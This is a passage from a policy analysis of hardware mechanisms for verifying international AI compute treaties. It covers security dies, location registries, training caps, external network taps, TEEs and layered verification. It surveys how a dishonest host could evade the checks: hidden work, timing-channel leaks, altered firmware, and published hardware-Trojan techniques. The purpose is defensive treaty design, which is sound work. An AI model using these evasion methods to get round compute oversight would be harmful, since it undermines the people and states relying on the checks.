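For a larger group, the host would have to commit to the model's weights throughout training and let auditors recompute some of the steps. The model should start from random weights generated from a number the verifying state supplies, so that the host cannot start with a model it has already trained. The auditors should also recompute the steps where the weights changed most, because the host could replace the whole model in a single step that a random sample would probably miss. If every step follows from the one before, the declared operations are enough to explain the finished model. Computation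 used to produce the training data, such as text written by another model, would have to be counted separately.

*Undeclared work.* A dishonest compute die can violate a ban on undeclared work simply by not reporting what it runs. An interlock shows which accelerators could have cooperated on hidden work, but not whether they did any. Accounting for the fleet's capacity can limit hidden work but not rule it out, so a treaty should set a numerical limit. Inspectors could hope to test a claim of "less than 10²⁵ undeclared operations a year", though for the example fleet they would have to account for more than 99 percent of capacity. No such limit would rule out a few minutes of hidden inference. The best remedy for that is to recompute everything that leaves the data centre.

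*Licence.* The security die can detect that a licence has expired but does not observe whether the compute die stops. An interlock can block all further data, which for some purposes is nearly as good as stopping the compute die. A single accelerator cut off from all the others would need about 1,600 years to reach the cap, even at the H100's peak rate, and nobody could read its results. To stop the compute die from calculating, the security die has to control its power, which works equally well whether the security die sits in the data path or beside it.

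*Confidentiality.* The host can read the security die's design and see what its reports contain. A dishonest compute die could still leak information by hiding it in the values it supplies or in the timing of messages it relays. If each day's report were a single yes or no, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 256 days, and the false answers would bring inspectors long before then.

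Location replies can also leak information through their timing. If the compute die could choose among 1,000 distinguishable delays, each reply would carry about 10 bits. The host can prevent this by putting its own gateway between the accelerators and the landmark, and having it release every reply at the same fixed interval after the challenge arrives. The verifying state can safely allow this, because extra delay only makes the chips seem farther away. If the round trip stays under one millisecond, the reply would still prove that the security die was within 150 kilometres of the landmark, and would reveal little else.

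### A registry of chip locations

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. An agreement to register chip locations is among the easier ones for a security die to support.

Suppose two states list every AI accelerator and its site, and each security die must answer a challenge from a landmark once an hour. For the example fleet, that is about 28 challenges a second, which one ordinary server could handle. The registry depends on each security die being genuine and near its landmark, and both claims hold even if the compute die beside it is dishonest. If the compute die blocked or delayed the replies, it would only trigger an inspection of the site.

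Most of the weaknesses would remain even if the compute die were honest. For example, the host might have accelerators without a security die, because they are too old or because a factory secretly left it out. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to register chip factories and data centres as well as chips, including AI chips without the security hardware.

A 150-kilometre limit also identifies only a region, so the host could move accelerators from the declared data centre to a secret one across the city, and they would still pass. A landmark inside the data centre could set a much tighter limit. A round trip of 10 microseconds would put the security die within 1.5 kilometres of the landmark, if the die could reply that quickly.

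Neighbouring machines could help verify location. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that keep confirming that the others are still nearby, so moving one unnoticed would require moving them all. This alone shows that the machines are together, but not where they are. If audited security dies timed one another's replies, a single trusted landmark in the building could establish the whole group's location. Compute dies relaying the messages could again only delay them.

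### A cap on training runs

A cap of 10²⁶ operations is much harder for the hardware to support. If the security die sits beside the path, nearly every relevant claim fails, and the treaty would depend on evidence from other sources. Whether the claims hold with the die in the path depends on how the host organises its fleet.

The verifying state does not have to prove that no undeclared work took place. It needs to show only that no group of accelerators able to share data could have reached the cap. Suppose the host divides the example fleet into 20 separate clusters of 5,000 and clears each cluster's memory every 90 days. At the H100's peak rate, one cluster could perform at most

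5,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

in that time, or 77 percent of the cap. It does not matter what the compute dies reported, or whether some of the work was secret.

The margin is fairly thin. Compute dies that run 1.3 times as fast as their data sheet states would use it up, while clusters of 1,000 would leave room for an error of more than sixfold. The host must also be unable to carry a half-trained model from one period or cluster to the next. The interlocks can help with data that crosses them, but inspectors would have to deal with the disks.

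If the host wants to use all 100,000 accelerators for one project, this limit no longer helps. The verifying state would then need to recompute parts of the declared training and account for the rest of the fleet's capacity. It could not rely on trustworthy operation counters, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototypes. A practical treaty might therefore let small, isolated clusters operate with few checks and reserve recomputation for large ones. Hosts would then have a reason to keep their projects separate.

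### How the designer changes the verdicts

These verdicts assume a compute die that helps the host cheat. American inspectors checking Nvidia accelerators in China would have little reason to suspect the die of this. Once they had established that China had not replaced the firmware, they could trust the counters and expect a halt signal to work. The training cap could then survive with the security die beside the path, even for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, although China could still attack the hardware physically.

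China's doubts would be greater in this case. It would need the fixed report format and its own filter to guard against leaks. It would also need protection from false accusations, because a hidden function could delay location replies enough to make the accelerators seem to have left the country. The registry should let a host answer such an accusation by showing inspectors the accelerators.

If the accelerators were Huawei's, American inspectors would have to apply the table as it stands. The location registry would work about as well as before, but enforcing the training cap would depend on small clusters or recomputation. China would have little reason to fear that Huawei's compute die was leaking secrets to Washington, so the confidentiality claim would be easier to satisfy.

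With a third country's accelerators, the designer might be helping either side, so the verifying state should disregard the counters and the host should filter the reports. The registry again changes least.

A treaty between the United States and China would probably involve several of these cases. American inspectors could accept an Nvidia counter in Shanghai, but Chinese inspectors would have no reason to accept the same counter in Texas. A treaty that relied on such counters in both countries would therefore give only the United States evidence it could believe. Giving China equal assurance would require interlocks and recomputation for American accelerators in the United States, and China would probably insist on that before accepting inspections itself.

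## Is the audited die worth having, compared with auditing more or watching from outside?

Most of these verdicts assume that someone has built or altered the compute die to report false information. If that is very unlikely, even a security die beside the data path supplies useful evidence. If it is likely, treaty funds might be better spent on a wider audit or on monitors outside the machines.

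### Secret alterations in the laboratory

A malicious change to a chip, called a hardware Trojan, can be extremely small. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues made one without adding circuitry, by changing the dopants, the impurities that make silicon conduct, in some existing transistors. The wiring stays the same, so the change is hard to detect by close optical inspection or by comparison with a chip known to be good. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the researchers tried the method on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. If someone altered a security die's random number generator this way, an attacker might be able to guess the die's keys.

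A2, which Yang and colleagues described in 2016, is a tiny analogue circuit that fits into an empty spot on a chip. Its capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire often enough to fill the capacitor, but an attacker can write one that does. Once full, the capacitor flips a bit that gives the attacker's program control of the processor.

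In 2014 Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made Trojan would probably go unreported.

In both attacks, a factory corrupts an honest design. A dishonest designer could simply put an ordinary hidden circuit in the compute die, because auditors never open it. The exotic Trojans are a bigger threat to the security die, which auditors do scan.

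### What a microscope can find

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested such scanning on four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team introduced 40 differences between the chips and their design files. The other team photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope and searched 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. It found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the search also raised 360 false alarms.

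Better microscopes would solve only part of this problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a new comparison method, which missed none of the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But on every chip it also found cells that do different things yet look the same, or nearly the same, from the back. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which swaps 1s and 0s. The 28-nanometre chip had the most pairs.

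Dorschel and colleagues used these swaps to design a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have. OpenTitan, one of the suggested starting points for a security die, uses the same core. Engineers working on an open design can leave out the look-alike cells from the start, with little increase in area or loss of speed. They can also choose an older manufacturing process, where fewer cells look alike.

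Changes to dopants remain hard to find. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques make dopants visible, but they expect good images of a whole die to be expensive. Even the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much to image well as a metal layer, according to an estimate cited in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). *Trojan Awakener* (2021) instead uses a laser to image a chip's logic states, which can expose dormant malicious circuits. Baker and colleagues think that removing and scanning selected layers may reveal even analogue Trojans such as A2.

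Larger dies take much longer to photograph. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours for just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about eight days for a security die of 5 square millimetres and 3.4 years for a compute die of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of an H100. These figures cover only the layer that contains the cells, and the compute die's finer features would take longer. Auditors could divide the work among many microscopes. Baker and colleagues also suggest grinding each of several copies down to a different layer, so that technicians can scan all the layers at once.

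### Every chip, a special batch or only the firmware

The alteration has to be technically feasible, and people also have to carry it out and keep quiet about it. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know of a change to an existing chip's masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon. Software enforces approvals, several levels of staff sign off, and tests check for anomalies.

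Dorschel and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a single person with access to the files could swap cells unnoticed. Both may be right, since swapping a few cells is a much smaller job than adding a function that falsifies an accelerator's reports. People would have to design that function, test it, hide it from colleagues and later operate it. If 30 people knew, and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of telling someone, the chance of a leak would be 26 percent within a year and 78 percent within five.

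The designer could put the function into every chip from the start. There would then be no late change to attract attention, and most engineers might take the circuit for a test feature. But every customer would receive it, including foreign laboratories and intelligence services with good microscopes. If anyone found it, the discovery could destroy the company's exports. The designer would also have to finish the function years before the chips were in use, perhaps before anyone had agreed on the treaty's rules.

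Making a special batch for the host's own data centres avoids exposing the function to foreign customers, but the batch needs its own masks and the cooperation of a factory that may be in another country. Auditors could also find the batch without a trusted design, by comparing dies with one another. If it made up a tenth of the fleet, a random sample of 29 dies would be enough, as with the package seals. However, scanning 29 compute dies completely would take about 100 microscope-years at the rate above. Auditors would probably compare only a few regions of each die, and might miss the region that differs.

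Changing only the firmware is much cheaper. A small team could write the altered firmware, and the host could install it after one inspection and remove it before the next. Even on an honestly built die, it could falsify many of the reports that a security die beside the path relies on. The host would need either a valid signature, which it could demand from its own designer, or a flaw that let it bypass the signature check. Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

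Firmware is also easier to police than silicon. Baker and colleagues suggest making the firmware check impossible to switch off, adding a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the die runs without approved firmware, and sending surprise queries with short deadlines. All three measures depend on the silicon being unaltered. A verifying state should probably treat altered firmware as the likely threat, and altered silicon as less likely but much harder to remove.

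### Auditing more of the package

Auditors could audit only part of the compute die. The obvious candidate is the interface block, the circuits that receive the security die's signals, supply its reports and drive the external links. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components to save time. The designer could also disclose this block without revealing how the arithmetic units work.

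The audit would show that the halt signal reaches a real circuit and that the root of trust is not a decoy. It could not show that the rest of the die lacks a second path, or that the counters cover every arithmetic unit. A trustworthy block inside a compromised die has much the same weakness as a trustworthy security die beside one.

Scanning samples of the whole compute die would close this gap in principle, if the designer disclosed everything. But that would require comparing the scanned layout with the higher-level description that engineers can read, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A confidential computing system could search the secret design for backdoors and report only its conclusions, but the auditors would need to trust the hardware it ran on, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

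Designers could also move functions off the compute die. Some server processors already have a separate input/output die, often made on an older process, that handles their external connections. If an accelerator had one and auditors could open it, it would work as an interlock without adding another hop to the data path. But it would be much larger than a security die, and auditing 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about five months. It would also contain the fast link circuits that makers are keen to protect.

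Each stack of high-bandwidth memory also has a base die, which passes data between the memory and the compute die. An audited base die could count reads and writes, which would give a rough, independent estimate of any work that used the memory. The compute die could still encrypt its data to make snapshots of the memory unreadable.

An audited input/output die looks like the best of these options because it puts the audited part in the data path. The counters could still give false readings, however. The designer would also have to agree to the audited die and build it into a new accelerator, as with the active interposer.

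### A perimeter of glass and guards

The opposite approach leaves the accelerators closed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya urges researchers to give much lower priority to processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. The draft cites the dopant attack and three decades of work by arms-control researchers who, according to Cankaya, failed to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, except for extremely minimal chips.

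That record is a reason to be wary of adding functions to a security die, though it does not rule out having one. A chip that only compares hashes is close to what worked in arms control, while a guarantee processor that counts operations, enforces licences and recomputes results is much further from it.

Cankaya's system would work roughly as follows:

1. The host groups its accelerators into units, which could be as small as a few hundred for inference. Inspectors confirm that only monitored cables lead out.
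2. On each cable, a passive splitter copies the light to the verifying state's network tap. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect with a microscope.
3. Like the gateway described earlier, the tap sends out only hashes of the traffic. It computes them with fixed circuits, which leave no software to attack.
4. Another splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets.
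5. The host's gateway converts the tap's signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on at a different time. This removes messages hidden in the light or the timing. The tap receives a copy, so the host cannot change the hashes unnoticed.
6. Later, the verifying state picks hashes at random. The host takes the matching data to a sealed room in its data centre, where computers supplied by the host, the verifying state and a third party each check the work. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

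Each side has to trust only its own chips and some optical parts that contain no logic. The computers in the room can use untrusted accelerators for the heavy arithmetic, as long as they don't give the accelerators the claimed answer.

A rigged compute die can still miscount in this system, but nobody relies on its counters. The output of its hidden work is useful only if it gets past the taps, for instance by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out the 810-gigabyte Llama model would take about 205 years, but sending a 600-kilobyte report written by a hidden model would take 80 minutes.

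The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifying state's computers handle the host's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. One of those computers could leak a bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since people outside would see that no verdict was issued. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on such faults that would trigger an investigation.

Cankaya's target is for the retrofit to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $30,000 per accelerator, the example fleet would cost $3 billion, so 1 percent would be $30 million. Aarne and Petrie's rough figure of 5 percent for built-in security hardware would come to $150 million. But nobody has built the retrofit system, and Cankaya's targets may not fully reflect the cost of guards, who would have to watch the perimeter, the cables and everyone who entered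 for as long as the treaty lasted.

Several parts are also missing. The most advanced filter for removing hidden messages from network traffic ran on a reprogrammable switch, and nobody has yet built such a filter in fixed circuits. It is unclear how to install the taps securely or power them. Much of the traffic leaving a server is unrelated to AI models, but the host would still have to store it or reproduce it exactly.

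### What a die inside the package adds

The best argument for a security die is that it can reach links that an outside monitor may not. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual accelerators, or between an accelerator and its memory, from outside. Engineers would have to modify proprietary connections that carry terabytes a second. Cankaya leaves the links inside a unit untapped, partly because the filters would slow them down. A designer who plans for an interlock from the start can route those links through it.

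For a training cap, this extra reach is worth less than it seems. At the example fleet's rate, a unit of 300 accelerators would need about 26 years to reach the cap, so the verifying state can largely ignore what happens inside the unit. A training cluster is harder to monitor because the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster, in which case taps at the edge would miss a second run inside it. But external taps could also cover the links between racks, and no single rack could reach the cap in a useful time.

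Defenders of the security die could reply that tapping all those links would be a huge undertaking. At 100 gigabytes a second each, 100,000 taps would fill 10,000 one-terabyte drives every second, so they could store only samples. An interlock can pass or block data as it arrives, and its encryption keeps unapproved accelerators out of the cluster. A tap can only report a forbidden connection, which is enough for verification but not for enforcement.

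A security die is also harder to detach than an external tap, because it stays in the sealed package with the accelerator when a host moves it to a secret site, while the tap is left behind. A dishonest compute die might run without the security die, but the host would have to break the seal or explain why the security die had stopped reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty hardware should aim for such evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than try to withstand every attack.

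However, because the audited die is in every package, the host has plenty of copies to practise on. Cankaya warns that an attacker can test methods in secret on a replica and use only those that prove reliable. This applies to external monitors too, but the verifying state can keep changing them. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details of a verification system to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about unknown checks, but the design of an audited die cannot be kept confidential.

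The case against the security die is that most checks that still work when the compute die is dishonest can also be done from outside the package. A guarded cluster can rerun a sample of the work, a gateway can limit what leaves the building, and a switch in the rack can cut the power. Inspectors can count accelerators and fit a sealed location device beside them. None of this requires the compute die's designer to cooperate, and most of it could work with chips already in use.

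Outside monitoring could also arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months. The research needed first may take considerably longer. Engineers can also replace a flawed tap, whereas they usually cannot repair a flawed die inside a sealed package.

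### The dispute over trusted execution environments

A similar dispute in 2026 concerns security features that chipmakers already sell. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The processor also provides an attestation of which program it loaded. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z argues for more optimism about TEEs than Cankaya shows.

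Her case is largely economic. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have built private AI services on TEEs. Each has to convince users that it cannot read their data, so it has commercial reasons to fix security flaws and open its software to outside checks. A treaty could build on that work. A service that can prove it protects privacy could also prove that it applies agreed safety filters.

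Cankaya objects that TEEs depend on trust in the supply chain, and that rival governments are unlikely to believe a commercial company could resist attacks by a foreign state, let alone pressure from its own government. Gloria Z agrees with much of this. She considers hardware auditability the biggest problem and shares the worry that someone could misuse keys held by the vendor. She proposes more open hardware, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

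An audited security die that generates its own keys would answer part of that objection. It would not solve the other problem Gloria Z describes, which is that a TEE attests to one program while the machine could run another beside it. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its operator hides 1 percent of that capacity. The hidden part performs 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days, and every statement about the other 99 percent could still be true. She says this accounting problem has no settled solution, so open security hardware would leave her, much like Cankaya, looking for evidence from power meters, memory tests and recomputation.

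### Layers that fail separately

Baker and colleagues would combine the approaches. They propose six largely independent layers, each meant eventually to be able to verify compliance on its own. A dishonest compute die affects them very differently:

| Layer | Effect of a dishonest compute die | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Its reports become worthless | Flawed chips may need replacing |
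| Network taps | Still record traffic, but not the work behind it | Fastest links are hard to reach |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Still measure, but converting power to operations may rely on the designer's figures | Large margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | None, and staff may reveal the alteration | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | None, and staff may reveal the alteration | People may lie successfully |
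| National intelligence | None, and spies may discover the alteration | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues count flexHEGs among the network taps. That classification fits a security die in the path, but one beside the path should be grouped with the chip's own features, because it relies on the same reports. Adding one beside the path therefore gives a treaty little extra protection against a compute die that misreports.

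Independence matters more than the number of layers. If three layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

If one hidden function in the compute die defeats two of them, only 50 percent remains. Recomputation can fail in the same way if the checking cluster uses the same model of accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its code to run on the verifying state's own hardware, or emulating the accelerator on trusted chips. One interviewee estimated that emulation would take about 10,000 times the resources of the original computation, so it would suit only very small samples.

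The layers that rely on people are the easiest to start with, and they cover the compute die's greatest weakness, the number of people needed to corrupt it. They also cover the AI work, since some of the people behind a hidden training run might talk. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the staff involved, and that a government could choose and watch a small team very carefully.

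A treaty in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on people and on monitors outside the machines. It could also rely on the security die in later accelerators, if their designers put the die in the path. They would have to decide this early, because a die placed beside the path cannot be moved into it once the chips are in use.
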